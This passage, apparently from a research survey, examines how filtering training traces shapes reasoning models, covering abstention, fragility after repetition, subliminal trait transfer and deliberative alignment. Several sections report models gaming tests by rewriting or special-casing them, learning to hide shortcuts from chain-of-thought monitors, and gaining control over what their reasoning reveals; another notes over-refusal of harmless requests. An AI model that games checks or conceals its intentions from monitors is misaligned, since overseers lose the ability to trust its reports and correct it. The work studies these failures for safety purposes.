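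Some of that drop probably reflects the larger model's style, but an outcome filter could have a similar effect on a model's own traces. The untrained model backtracked 12.9 times when it succeeded and 31.4 times when it failed, presumably because it succeeded mostly on easier problems. Keeping only the successes would therefore select traces with less backtracking. Limiting the number of traces per problem, as described earlier, would reduce this bias.

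Despite backtracking less, the fine-tuned model beat the one trained with reinforcement learning on problems like those it had trained on. It improved much less on unfamiliar problems. On problems adapted from research papers, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 19.1% to 19.5%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 25.0%. The loss of backtracking may have contributed to the smaller gain, but the fine-tuned model also learned from another model's text, while the model trained with reinforcement learning learned from its own.

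### Questions left without an answer

Models fine-tuned to show a particular trait can fail to answer hard questions. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* measured how often this happened after Qwen3-32B trained on 9,963 traces and answers by Claude Opus, written from a philosophical outlook centred on impermanence. On GPQA, a set of hard graduate-level science questions, the share of responses with a final answer fell from about 98% to 71%, and accuracy fell from about 70% to 50.5%. Missing answers explain only part of the drop in accuracy, because the trained model also did worse than the original on the questions it did answer.

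The likely cause is the source of the text, since the training had nothing to do with persistence or science. Mixing in 2,956 of Qwen3-32B's own responses to ordinary requests, about 23% of the training examples, brought the share of responses containing an answer back to 96% and accuracy to 65.2%. In a related run, Claude Sonnet responded to the same requests instead. Only 52.5% of the trained model's responses then contained an answer, compared with 99.0% when Qwen3-32B had written the added examples.

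Training Qwen3-32B on-policy, with philosophical examples it wrote itself, preserved more of its accuracy on GPQA but taught it less of the intended behaviour. Another way to preserve accuracy was to mask the 5% of tokens to which the original model gave the lowest probability, which raised accuracy from 48.0% to 63.3% in one version of the training. When the goal is to teach persistence, masking might remove the words that begin a second attempt, as might weighting tokens by the model's own probability.

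### When giving up is right

Some problems have no solution, and others leave out a fact needed to answer them. A model is right to decline these, but the trace can look like one where it gave up too early on a solvable problem, since in both cases the model tries, fails and writes that it can't solve the problem. A behaviour filter that checks only the trace will remove both kinds of trace.

Many training sets contain no problems where abstaining is the right response. For their second stage, Bounhar and colleagues discarded problems that were underspecified or had no single correct answer, and Sheikh used only mathematics problems with one integer answer. This makes answers easy to check, but it also makes every abstention a mistake, so an outcome filter removes them all.

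A benchmark that counts only correct answers can hide the harm that training does. In an invented example, 10 of 100 problems have no answer, and a model declines to answer 8 of these and 40 of the 90 solvable ones. Training halves both numbers, so the model now answers 24 problems that it used to decline, 20 of them solvable. If it gets 30% of those 20 right, it adds 6 correct answers and 18 wrong ones. The benchmark would show a gain of six points, but users would benefit only if a wrong answer does less than a third as much harm as a right answer does good.

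*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 earlier models on 20 datasets that included questions with unknown answers, missing details and false premises. Reasoning training reduced abstention by 24% on average. The comparison covers reasoning training in general, so it doesn't isolate the effect of filtering out traces in which the model gives up.

A developer can avoid part of the problem by judging the task as well as the trace. If another attempt at the same task succeeded within the budget, the task was solvable, and the filter can safely drop the attempts that gave up. If every attempt failed, leaving the task out is better than treating each abstention as a fault. A narrower filter could drop only traces that cite a lack of tokens or capacity, the criterion Igbinedion and colleagues used to count give-ups. This would keep correct statements that a puzzle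 is impossible, but also false ones like those o4-mini made about River Crossing.

The training data also has to include good abstentions. River Crossing with a three-person boat provides both good and bad ones, because the puzzle becomes impossible at six pairs of people. The developer would drop claims of impossibility for five pairs and keep well-argued ones for six. The final answer should stay in the loss for these examples, because that is where the model tells the user there is no solution.

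### Repeated solutions and later training

Developers often train a reasoning model again, for example to follow everyday instructions, and users fine-tune released models for their own purposes. Sheikh tested how much reasoning ability a model keeps after such training. He trained Qwen3.5-9B-Base on its own correct mathematics solutions in three ways, with the same number of updates. He trained one model, the drilled model, on 579 solutions about eight times each. He trained a second on 4,480 solutions once each, and a third on the drilled model's 579 problems, repeated equally often but with a new correct solution almost every time.

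The three were equally accurate at the end of this training. Each then trained further on data without mathematics problems. The table shows accuracy on competition problems when Sheikh opened the reasoning block for the model.

| Later training | Drilled | Solutions seen once | New solution each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.4% | 94.6% | 94.6% |
| One pass through 8,544 everyday instructions | 86.0% | 94.8% | 95.0% |
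| 20 updates on instructions, at triple the learning rate | 59.3% | 94.7% | 94.9% |
| 20 updates on puzzles with bare answers, at triple the learning rate | 22.5% | 94.8% | 94.2% |

The first kind of later training is realistic, and it lowered the drilled model's score by about nine points. Sheikh designed the other two as stress tests to magnify differences, so a developer should not normally expect a drop to 22.5%. The third model was trained on the same few problems just as often and its score barely fell, which suggests that the repeated texts caused the drop. In repeats of the experiment, the drilled model's score always fell more than the others', but the extra drop in the first stress test ranged from 13 to 61 points.

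Filtering for correct answers raised the initial score but did not reduce the later drop. On a variant of Countdown, Sheikh trained one model repeatedly on 579 unfiltered samples from a model trained by reinforcement learning, and another on 579 correct samples only. After the stress test with bare answers, the unfiltered version fell from 75.5% to 6.0% and the filtered one from 81.5% to 11.7%. A model that had seen 6,400 unfiltered samples about once each fell only from 77.9% to 75.8%.

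On mathematics, the damaged models often stopped after a few lines or repeated themselves, and their average response length fell from 3,058 tokens to 867 after the harsher stress test. On Countdown, they instead kept searching without success, and about nine in ten responses hit the 16,384-token limit. Later training can therefore make a model that had stopped giving up early appear to do so again, or the reverse.

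### Why repetition makes a model fragile

The explanation may lie partly in the form of training. Sheikh used LoRA, which leaves a model's original weights fixed and adds an adapter, the product $UV$ of two small matrices, to each weight matrix. A training step that changes the two by $\Delta U$ and $\Delta V$ changes their product by approximately

$$U\,\Delta V + \Delta U\,V$$

The same step in $V$ moves the weights further when $U$ is larger. Drilling made $U$ about twice as large as in the model that saw each solution once. Five updates of the instruction stress test then moved the drilled model's weights 2.4 times as far as the other model's.

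This suggests merging the finished adapter into the original weights and starting a new one, in which $U$ is zero. When Sheikh did this, the realistic stage did not harm the drilled model, which scored 96.2%. It still fell to 86.4% in the instruction stress test, while the model that had seen its solutions once stayed at 95.1%. So the size of the adapter can't be the whole explanation, and Sheikh treats the account as unproven.

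No number of training passes is obviously safe. After three passes, the drilled mathematics model lost at most about three points in either stress test, but after five it lost 9.5 points in the instruction test. On Countdown, the loss was already about 18 points after three passes, with or without the filter.

### Restoring and protecting the reasoning

A little more training recovered most of the lost reasoning. After the instruction stress test, Sheikh trained the drilled model on its original version's correct solutions to new problems. Five updates closed 98% of the gap with the model that had seen its solutions once. Twenty updates on reasoning about ordinary chat requests, with almost no mathematics, worked just as well. The later training had evidently suppressed the habit of reasoning things through but left the mathematical ability largely intact. Forcing the damaged models to continue,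 as described earlier, recovered much less.

Prevention can take little effort too. Sheikh replaced 6.25% of each later batch with the drilled model's original solutions. With this change, the model scored 91.5% instead of 59.3% after the instruction stress test, and 55.8% instead of 22.5% after the harsher test. Using a new solution each time a problem was revisited prevented the damage altogether in these mathematics experiments, and developers who sample many attempts per problem may already have enough solutions to do this.

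Hard problems are the exception because, at a pass rate of 15%, collecting eight correct solutions takes about 53 attempts on average. A developer who wants to give hard problems more weight will therefore be tempted to repeat the few correct solutions available. Repetition can also raise the score right after training, as it did for Ren and colleagues. That score is weak evidence that the gain will last, so the developer should test the model again after some later training.

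Avoiding repetition protects a skill less from later fine-tuning when the skill is new to the model. In the base-7 multiplication experiment, all three versions lost 11 to 19 points after 60 updates on everyday instructions, and the version trained on new solutions lost the most.

A model can also lose a trained habit while keeping the underlying ability. After the instruction stress test, none of the mathematics models that Sheikh checked still opened its reasoning block unprompted, including the one that had seen each solution only once. Persistence is also a habit, so ordinary instruction data could erode it even in a model that still solves problems when made to reason.

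*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* found the same kind of erosion in the model with the philosophical outlook. The training was meant to reduce the model's misconduct in staged scenarios, such as ones where it could commit murder. Further training on Qwen3-32B's own ordinary responses restored the model's accuracy on GPQA but undid as much as 88% of the improvement in conduct. A version first trained on documents about the philosophy lost at most 39% of its improvement, though each figure comes from a single run.

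The model misbehaved in 4% of scenarios when the ordinary responses were mixed in from the start. In a separate experiment that added them afterwards, it misbehaved in 41%, about as often as before any training. A developer who adds general on-policy data to protect other abilities should therefore mix it with the persistent traces from the beginning. Keeping a few of those traces in every later stage might also preserve the habit, but Sheikh's tests of this measured accuracy with the reasoning block already open, so they can't show whether a model would keep working on its own.

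## Can filtered data still teach the behaviour that was filtered out?

A developer can filter a behaviour out of the training data and still teach it. The simplest reason is that some examples get past the filter. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gave models a Countdown problem in one file and the program that tests the solution in another, and let them edit both. A model could pass by solving the problem or by rewriting the test. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote about 16,000 traces, and an outcome filter kept the 15,599 that passed. In about 1.2% of these, the model had cheated.

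Models fine-tuned on this set hardly ever cheated at first, but several began cheating within 100 steps of reinforcement learning that rewarded passing the test. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct ended up cheating on 96% of problems, although it did not learn to cheat when trained with reinforcement learning alone. Testing the models right after fine-tuning would have missed what they had learned from the 1.2%.

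A stricter check of the answers would have caught those traces. But removing every cheating answer is not always enough either.

### A clean dataset that increased cheating

In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) set out to train a model to exploit its grading, with only honest answers as training data. They gave GPT-4o-mini short programming problems with a few test cases, one of which was wrong. Correct code fails that test, so to pass it the model has to add a special case that returns the wrong output for that one input.

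1. Sample. A system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's request) told the model to pass the tests even if it had to special-case, or it would earn no reward. The model wrote ten attempts per problem, each with some reasoning followed by code. It special-cased about 28% of the time under this prompt.
2. Filter. A language model judged each attempt. For every problem with at least one honest attempt, the experimenters kept one of these at random. They also checked the data by hand and removed two or three cheats that the judge had missed, which left 146 examples.
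3. Train. They deleted the system prompt and fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on what remained. They call this re-contextualisation. A control model trained on honest attempts with the system prompt left in.

On new problems of the same kind, the control model cheated less than before training, while the re-contextualised model cheated significantly more than before. The latter cheated nearly as often as a model trained only on cheating attempts with the prompt left in. That comparison is a little misleading, as one commenter on the post objected, because a model trained with the prompt in place may mostly learn to cheat when told to. The objection doesn't affect the re-contextualised model's increase over the untrained model.

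Another commenter suspected that the judge had let cheats through. The hand check makes this unlikely, and so does an earlier version of the experiment that gave the same result without a judge. In that version, the model reasoned and then chose between an honest program and a special-cased one. The evidence still comes from only one kind of task and a very small dataset. Azarbal and colleagues do not think this mechanism explains why leading models cheat today.

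### What the honest attempts were thinking about

The filter had judged only the code. A language model reviewed the reasoning in the 146 examples and found that 50% mentioned the test cases, 32% stated an intention to pass them and 20% noted that one was wrong. In one example, the task was to return the largest of three numbers, but a test expected 10 when the largest was 30. The model solving it planned to return the first number in certain cases to satisfy the tests, then wrote code that correctly returned the largest. In a random sample of ten traces, Azarbal judged seven innocent, two suspicious and one borderline.

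The 20% figure suggests that few of these attempts show the model considering special-casing and deciding against it. In most of the others, it probably had not noticed that the test was wrong, so it had no reason to special-case.

A commenter suggested why such traces could outweigh 146 honest answers. The model may have much weaker expectations about how it reasons than about what it finally answers, so training shifts the reasoning more easily. The model then tends to keep its answers consistent with the new reasoning. A simple model makes the suggestion concrete. Let $a$ be the share of attempts in which the model sets out to satisfy the tests, and $g$ the chance that it cheats once it has done so. If it never cheats otherwise,

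$$P(\text{cheat}) = a\,g$$

Suppose that $g$ is 40%, and that $a$ is 10% under an ordinary prompt and 60% under the prompt that encourages cheating. The model then cheats in 4% of attempts under the ordinary prompt and 24% under the other. The filter removes those 24 attempts in every 100, but in 36 of the remaining 76 (47%), the model still sets out to satisfy the tests. Suppose that training on the remaining attempts without the prompt that encourages cheating raises $a$ to 47%, and that their honest answers halve $g$ to 20%. The model then cheats in 9% of attempts under the ordinary prompt, more than twice as often as before.

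Cheating can also fall under the same arithmetic. A model that starts with $a$ at 90% and $g$ at 80% cheats 72% of the time, and the same training would cut that rate to about 19% if it again halved $g$. This matches Azarbal and colleagues' results from training other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's honest attempts. Cheating rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had cheated often before the training.

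Another commenter attributed the effect to the selection of problems. On some problems cheating is awkward, so a model inclined to cheat can do little more than talk about it. If the filter mostly removes problems where cheating is easy, training on the rest reinforces the most cheating-minded behaviour those problems allow. He gave an 80% chance that keeping one honest attempt per problem would at least halve the part of the effect that carries over to other models. Azarbal replied that the dataset was already built this way, so most of his proposed fix was in place when the effect appeared. She also predicted that halving the share of traces that mention tests would shrink the effect by 40% in GPT-4o-mini and by 70% in the other models.

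### Changing the prompt

The wording of the traces can't be the whole explanation, because honest attempts written under the same prompt reduced cheating when that prompt stayed in place. The prompt also changes how probable the reasoning is for the model. A phrase about passing the tests might have a probability of 0.5 when the prompt asks for it, but only 0.05 without the prompt. Removing the prompt would then make the loss on that phrase over four times as high, and training would push the model to think about tests without being asked.

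Developers use this effect on purpose. If a model works better with a long, carefully written prompt, they can sample with the prompt and train without it, so that the better behaviour becomes the default. The note about partial credit, suggested earlier as a replacement for STaR's hint, would teach persistence in the same way, but it could also teach any other behaviour it prompted. In a few of the partial-credit runs in the pre-commit-hook experiment, the model mentioned grading. Once the note is removed, such a run becomes an example of thinking about credit that nobody has offered, so a developer should drop the run or mask the remark.

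Keeping the sampling prompt during training avoids the mismatch, but may tie the behaviour to that prompt. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied inoculation prompting, in which developers train a model on bad behaviour under a prompt that requests or excuses it, to keep the model from behaving badly under other prompts. The trained models behaved well on ordinary questions but misbehaved when a system prompt resembled the inoculation prompt, even if the system prompt had the opposite meaning. Training on the model's own outputs or including reasoning traces written by another model weakened this effect but did not eliminate it.

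A model trained on a mix of bad and harmless data can still misbehave when a prompt triggers it. When 20% of the fine-tuning examples contained insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of ordinary questions, but to 22.3% when the prompt asked for answers formatted as a Python string. Although filtered data would not contain such overt misbehaviour, a developer who generates training traces under a special prompt should still test the trained model with that prompt, without it, and with similar prompts.

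### Signals no reader can see

The filtered attempts could also carry traces of the sampling prompt that no reader would notice. Cloud, Le and colleagues had shown in 2025 that this can happen, and called it subliminal learning. In their main experiment, they told a teacher model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers, as Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) explain in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. A student trained on the lists came to prefer owls too. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect with code and reasoning traces. According to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), their format filter removed 23% to 38% of the number data, but the student still acquired the trait.

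The effect appears mainly when teacher and student start from the same model. Cloud and colleagues' theoretical argument shows why, and in a simple form it needs only one training step. Suppose the teacher is the starting model plus a small change $\delta$ to its parameters, which gives it the trait. On any input, its output differs from the starting model's by about $J\delta$, where the matrix $J$ records how the output responds to each parameter. A student that begins at the same starting point and takes one small gradient step towards the teacher's output changes its own parameters by $\Delta = \eta J^{\top} J \delta$, where $\eta$ is the step size. The two changes then satisfy

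$$\delta \cdot \Delta = \eta\,\lVert J\delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The student therefore never moves away from the teacher's change, and usually moves towards it, whatever the input is about. A student with a different starting point has a different $J$, so the guarantee does not hold.

The argument does not establish how large the movement is. It also assumes that the student matches the teacher's full output, whereas fine-tuning uses sampled text, some of which a filter has removed. Blank and colleagues found that plain gradient descent, the method in the argument, did not transfer preferences in language models. In their experiments, transfer required optimisers such as Adam, which scale the step separately for each parameter.

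Blank and colleagues trace most of the effect to a steering vector, a direction in the model's internal activations that shifts its behaviour when added to them. The teacher's prompt acts roughly like adding such a vector, and the student learns a similar one. When they removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, the student learned almost none of the preference. A vector for loving cats makes the teacher mention cats and also changes which digits it writes. A filter can remove the mentions, but the student can still learn the vector from the digits. The digit changes are specific to each model, which explains why the trait rarely transfers to a different one.

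If hidden signals alone explained the cheating result, GPT-4o-mini's attempts should have had little effect on other models. But in every model Azarbal and colleagues trained, the re-contextualised version cheated more than the version trained with the prompt left in, so the readable content of the traces probably matters. A hidden signal may also contribute, since the effect was strongest in GPT-4o-mini itself.

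### How far hidden transfer should worry a developer

Work from 2026 suggests that subliminal learning is real but fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) varied the rank of the LoRA adapter, which sets how many independent directions training can change in each weight matrix. A preference for cats transferred best at rank 8, and one for eagles at rank 64. The effect vanished with full fine-tuning, which updates all the weights, as it did in Blank and colleagues' experiments. It also depended on the prompt, with one student naming wolves in 50.4% of its answers under the system prompt from its training and in 12.9% without a system prompt.

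These limits are only partly reassuring, because developers often use LoRA, as Sheikh did for filtered reasoning traces, and usually test and deploy a model with the same prompt format used in training. The developer of a closed model also might not disclose its fine-tuning method, so nobody outside OpenAI can say whether the GPT-4o-mini experiment met the conditions for hidden transfer.

In ordinary rejection-sampling fine-tuning, the model learns from its own outputs under the same prompt, so there is no separate teacher whose trait could leak. A trait could leak if the sampling prompt differs, or if a later version of a model writes traces for an earlier one, as happens each time STaR restarts from the original model. The trait can be less arbitrary than a love of owls. Blank and colleagues tested a steering vector that made the teacher concise, which is close to stopping early. Across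 the vectors they tested, students generally acquired a trait if its vector worked well on the model.

Banning the words that reveal a trait can reduce what a student learns, but the teacher may then reveal the trait in another way. In *A balloon effect*, Kim and Choi (2026) applied bans while teachers were writing. When they banned digits, a teacher told to love snails wrote "snail" in its list of numbers. When they banned the name, it wrote fragments of it, and when they banned the first three letters, it used the first two. Across two models, 102 of 192 combinations of trait and format produced a new telltale pattern after a ban on the first pattern. The widest ban still cut what a student learned to about a quarter.

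These bans forced the teacher to write something else, whereas a filter only discards finished text. The result applies more closely to a developer who blocks phrases such as "this would take too long" during sampling. The model may then express the same inclination in words that the filter doesn't cover.

A loss mask may work better than filtering. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites a finding by Schrodi and colleagues that the transfer depends on a few divergence tokens, where teachers with different traits would write different things. Masking those tokens mostly removed the transfer. But if the goal is to teach persistence, a mask based on comparing a model that persists with one that gives up would also cover the words that begin a new attempt. The developer would have to compare teachers that differ only in the unwanted trait.

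A model used to filter traces could pass its own traits to the student. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) found that a judge model's hidden trait reached a student through the judge's scores, even though the student never saw the judge's writing. Keeping or dropping a trace conveys less information than a detailed score, so filtering should transmit traits more weakly, but no result here rules out transmission. Testing only for the removed trait might also miss a related one. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a teacher with one favourite colour can make its student more likely to name a different colour.

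### When the answer is masked

Azarbal and colleagues did not test answer masking, but their result suggests that it could lead to more cheating than training on the answers too. Every final answer in their data was honest, although some of the reasoning was not. In the simple model above, training on the reasoning raises $a$, the share of attempts in which the model sets out to satisfy the tests. Training on the honest code after such reasoning lowers $g$, the chance that the model then cheats. Answer masking would remove the second effect and keep the first. In the invented example, cheating would then rise to 19% instead of 9%.

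When the answer is masked, the model learns only from the trace, so the developer has to filter the trace itself. Masking would matter more here than with long traces, because only a paragraph or two of reasoning came before the program.

The opposite experiment, training on the code alone without the reasoning, would help to check this. Two commenters proposed it, and one guessed that most of the extra cheating would disappear. Azarbal agreed that the test would be valuable. If cheating still rose, hidden signals in the code would be a more likely cause.

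### Successful traces that contain reasons to quit

*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) gives another example of models reaching right answers after bad reasoning. The models were trained on valid traces for synthetic school mathematics, where a program could check every step. On the hardest problems, 31.6% of their correct answers came with invalid traces. An invalid step differs from a reason to quit, but a filter that checks only outcomes can let both through.

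Suppose 40% of a model's Tower of Hanoi traces contain a worry that the list of moves will be too long. The model quits after 10% of these worries with six disks and after 80% with ten. If every six-disk attempt that continues succeeds, an outcome filter keeps 96 of every 100 traces, and 36 of those contain the worry, so its rate falls only from 40% to 37.5%. A filter that only checks whether the model quit would keep the same traces. If the model learns to express the worry at that rate on every puzzle, and the worry remains as likely to lead to quitting, the share of ten-disk attempts it quits falls only from 32% to 30%.

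In one respect, answer masking is safer when the unwanted behaviour is giving up than when it is cheating. When a model voices a worry and then decides to carry on, the trace includes that decision, so it stays in the loss and may make quitting less likely. In the programming task, the honest choice often appeared only in the code, which masking excludes from the loss. Agents that persist mainly through their actions are closer to that case.

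Dropping all 36 worried traces would stop the model from learning to worry, but it would also discard 36 examples of carrying on despite the worry. Masking only the worried sentence seems better, as with the failed approaches discussed earlier. Igbinedion and colleagues did something simpler and trained only on successes without such worries. Either method needs a reader that can recognise the worry, and either could teach the model to quit silently.

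## Can traces be chosen for what they say without making them less informative?

A developer who drops traces in which the model expresses a worry or plans to satisfy the tests is selecting on what the model wrote as well as what it did. This can remove a bad habit, but it can also remove the text that would have let a reader notice the habit.

Developers have come to rely on such signs. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues used GPT-4o to monitor a stronger OpenAI model during its training on programming tasks. The stronger model had found two tricks for passing tests without doing the work. GPT-4o caught 95% of the cases where the model used them when it could read the traces, and 60% when it saw only the actions and outputs. A trace is informative in this sense if reading it helps to predict what the model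 does.

### Teaching a model to reason from rules

The best-known reason for choosing traces by content is to teach a model rules. Ordinary safety training shows a model which answers are acceptable and leaves it to infer the rules behind them. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) puts the rules into the traces instead.

1. OpenAI starts with a reasoning model trained to be helpful, without any safety data.
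2. For each safety-related request, it adds the relevant part of its written policy to the system prompt and samples a trace and an answer. The traces refer to the policy and apply it.
3. A judge model that also has the policy scores the results, and OpenAI filters them by score.
4. OpenAI deletes the policy from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on the traces and answers. The model now has to recall the rules, because it can no longer read them.
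5. Reinforcement learning follows, with the same judge supplying part of the reward.

In one example, a user sends an encoded message asking how to pay for something without the police finding out. In its trace, o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, decodes the message, notes that the user wants to evade the law, checks the request against the policy and concludes that it should refuse.

Deleting the policy before training works like deleting the system prompt in the experiment on honest programming answers, except that the model learns to think about rules instead of tests. The filter may be the least essential step, since a model given the policy will probably cite it in most traces anyway. Filtering would then mainly make the habit more consistent.

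OpenAI reports that o1 was better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro at resisting attempts to trick it into harmful answers, and that it refused fewer harmless requests. These models differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much selecting traces contributed.

### A thousand filtered examples

Smaller public experiments separate the parts better. In *STAR-1*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025) collected about 41,000 harmful requests and had DeepSeek-R1 respond to each with a matching safety policy in its prompt. GPT-4o then scored each response from 1 to 10 on whether it was safe, whether it applied only the relevant rules, and whether its reasoning was sound and agreed with the answer. Of these responses, 2,368 scored 10 on all three. The team chose 1,000 of them to cover a wide range of topics and sources, then fine-tuned five reasoning models on that set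 for five passes.

The table shows the share of safe responses across four sets of harmful requests and the average accuracy across five tests of mathematics, programming and knowledge. Three of the models also have a version trained on the same answers without the traces.

| Model | Safe: before | Safe: after | Safe: trained without traces | Accuracy: before | Accuracy: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
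| Qwen 1.5B | 35.8% | 90.3% | 54.1% | 44.2% | 43.0% |
| Qwen 7B | 45.4% | 93.3% | 79.2% | 60.4% | 57.4% |
| Llama 8B | 55.7% | 94.6% | 89.5% | 56.3% | 55.2% |
| Qwen 14B | 64.5% | 95.6% | not tested | 70.2% | 68.8% |
| Qwen 32B | 68.4% | 96.1% | not tested | 74.8% | 76.1% |

The traces mattered most for the smallest model. They may have helped partly by keeping the models reasoning, since Twist and colleagues found that training on answers alone can make models stop. Ordinary instruction-tuned models, which don't reason before answering, became slightly safer when trained without the traces than with them.

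Strict filtering helped too. Two of the models gave safe responses about 12 percentage points less often after training on 1,000 responses with middling scores than after training on the top-scoring ones. But GPT-4o scored the answers along with the traces, so this gain can't be attributed to the choice of reasoning.

A model that refuses everything would score perfectly on harmful requests. The trained models often refused requests in XSTest, a set of harmless requests that look dangerous. Wang, Tu and colleagues rewrote the harmful requests into harmless ones of similar form and added 915 responses to these requests to the training data. Across two models, the share of harmless requests answered rose from 68.9% to 78.1%, while the share of safe responses to harmful requests fell from 94.0% to 90.3%. Training for persistence has the opposite problem, because it can teach a model to continue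 when it should stop.

These results show that selecting traces for their content can change behaviour, because a separate model judged whether the final responses were safe. They don't show whether a reader can still tell from the traces when a model is about to misbehave. A model that has learned to cite a policy every time may cite it even when the policy had no effect on its decision. Some unsafe behaviour also remains after such training. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026), which trained weaker models on a stronger model's traces, attributes this behaviour to the base model.

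### When the words change and the behaviour doesn't

Selecting traces can add content to a model's reasoning, such as mentions of rules, or remove it. The worry with removal is that the model may learn to avoid certain words without changing its behavior.

This happened by accident at Google. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also affected the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% at the end, so even a reader who noticed every mention would have missed a larger share of them.

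Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes more detail from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and not part of any production model. Solution features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common during training. In a comparable run without access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty on the reasoning probably caused the fall in mentions. The penalty may not have caused the rise in shortcuts, which often become more common under reinforcement learning anyway.

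If those features track the shortcuts themselves, 100 shortcuts at the start became 126 at the end. About 46 of these went unmentioned, compared with 11 before, but the number mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. That drop of about 10% is much smaller than the 61% drop in how often words related to shortcuts appeared. Much of the 61% must therefore come from fewer such words per trace, or from attempts in which the model took no shortcut. In some of those attempts, the model may have stopped considering shortcuts that it would once have considered and rejected.

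### One round of filtering and many rounds of reward

In Google's case, a penalty was applied repeatedly during reinforcement learning. Filtering a set of traces once and fine-tuning on the rest puts much less pressure on the wording. A small calculation shows how much the repetition can matter.

Suppose a model takes a shortcut in 20 of 100 attempts and mentions it in 18 of those 20. A filter drops those 18, leaving 82 attempts, 2 of which contain an unmentioned shortcut. If the trained model reproduces this mix, its overall shortcut rate falls from 20% to 2.4%, while its rate of unmentioned shortcuts rises slightly, from 2% to 2.4%.

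Now suppose that the developer also requires each attempt to pass some tests, which honest attempts do half the time and shortcuts always do. The filter keeps 40 honest attempts and 2 silent shortcuts. If the developer samples again from the new model and repeats the whole procedure, each round halves the honest attempts but keeps all the silent shortcuts. After $n$ rounds, the odds of a silent shortcut are

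$$\frac{2}{80} \times 2^n$$

Shortcuts make up 4.8% of attempts after one round, 17% after three and 62% after six. The model behaves better than the original for the first three rounds and worse from the fourth on, and by then no trace mentions a shortcut.

Baker and colleagues found much the same pattern in a real training run. They gave a model programming tasks in which it could edit the tests, although its instructions forbade it. When rewarded only for passing, the model cheated increasingly often, and its traces openly described the cheating. They then added a monitor that read the traces and lowered the reward when it found an intention to cheat. After a little training, this produced a more capable model that cheated no more than the one trained without the monitor. After more training, the model learned to write innocent-looking traces and still cheated at a significant rate.

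Reinforcement learning keeps sampling new attempts, so the reward can also reinforce any new way the model happens to find of leaving its intention out of the trace. Filtering once can only spread the kinds of omissions already in the sample.

A single round still isn't safe in every case, because the calculation assumes that the model learns the whole pattern, including the honest actions. It might instead learn only to stop mentioning shortcuts while still taking them in 20% of attempts. This seems more likely when the developer masks the actions or the final answer, because the model then trains on the clean wording but not on the honest conduct that went with it. It also seems more likely when nearly all attempts at some kind of task contain open shortcuts, because the filter then removes most examples of that task and most of the evidence about what the model should do there.

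Giving up is less dangerous than cheating if the developer also checks the answers. Silent shortcuts spread in the calculation because they pass the tests. A model that silently quits on a hard problem usually gets the answer wrong, so an outcome filter removes most of these traces in every round. A filter that only looks for phrases such as "this would take too long" would miss them.

The distinction between one round of filtering and many can also be unclear. STaR and its successors filter again after each round of training. A developer may also rewrite a filter several times until the resulting model's traces look clean, which amounts to selecting by hand for models with clean traces. Baker and colleagues raise a similar concern that if developers fix only the flaws in a training environment that a trace monitor finds, training may favour the tricks that the monitor misses. They had not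 seen evidence of this.

### How little training it takes to change what traces say

In April 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published experiments that come closer to the milder case, because they used supervised fine-tuning on a small set of edited traces. Nishimura-Gasparian, the main contributor, wanted to know how easily a model can learn to control what it writes in its reasoning. A model with good control could leave incriminating plans out of its traces or add harmless explanations for suspicious actions. Most current models have very little control and often fail to follow even simple instructions, such as avoiding a particular word while reasoning.

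He built a separate training set for each of four open models: gpt-oss 20b and 120b, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B. Each model wrote traces for ordinary tasks. He then edited each trace to follow one of six instructions and added that instruction to the prompt. Some edits were mechanical, such as deleting every comma, putting the text in capitals or adding a set sentence at the end. For others, GPT-4.1 shortened the trace or translated it into another language. Each model trained on about 950 of these traces, but the main results come from a version saved after 240.

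On new prompts with the same kinds of instructions, all four models complied substantially more often than before. On a separate test with mostly different instructions, average compliance rose from 2.9% to 8.8%. One instruction, to write in capitals, appeared in both sets. Excluding it reduced the gain from 5.9 percentage points to 5.0, so most of the gain was transfer to different instructions. The gpt-oss models improved more than the Qwen models.

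The gains on the separate test varied widely by instruction. The largest were on instructions to write in capitals or lower case, to avoid certain words, and to repeat given sentences. One instruction was to begin and end the reasoning with a sentence stating that it was not suspicious. The trained gpt-oss 120b did both, while the untrained model left out the closing sentence. Compliance fell on instructions to ignore the question while reasoning and to keep to a word limit, although the training had included the word limit.

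Training sometimes improved control but made the reasoning worse. When asked to write "meow" between words, the trained gpt-oss 120b complied but did no coherent reasoning. Training had mixed effects on accuracy across the tasks.

Nishimura-Gasparian says the experiments did not show that the traces became less useful for monitoring. Compliance of 8.8% is still low, and the models changed their wording because a prompt asked them to, whereas the worry about filtering is that a model will leave things out unprompted. He also thinks developers are unlikely to train for this kind of control directly. The experiments do show that fine-tuning on a few hundred edited traces can change how a model reasons under instructions it has never trained on. Since so little data was enough, he suggests that the ability was already latent in the models.

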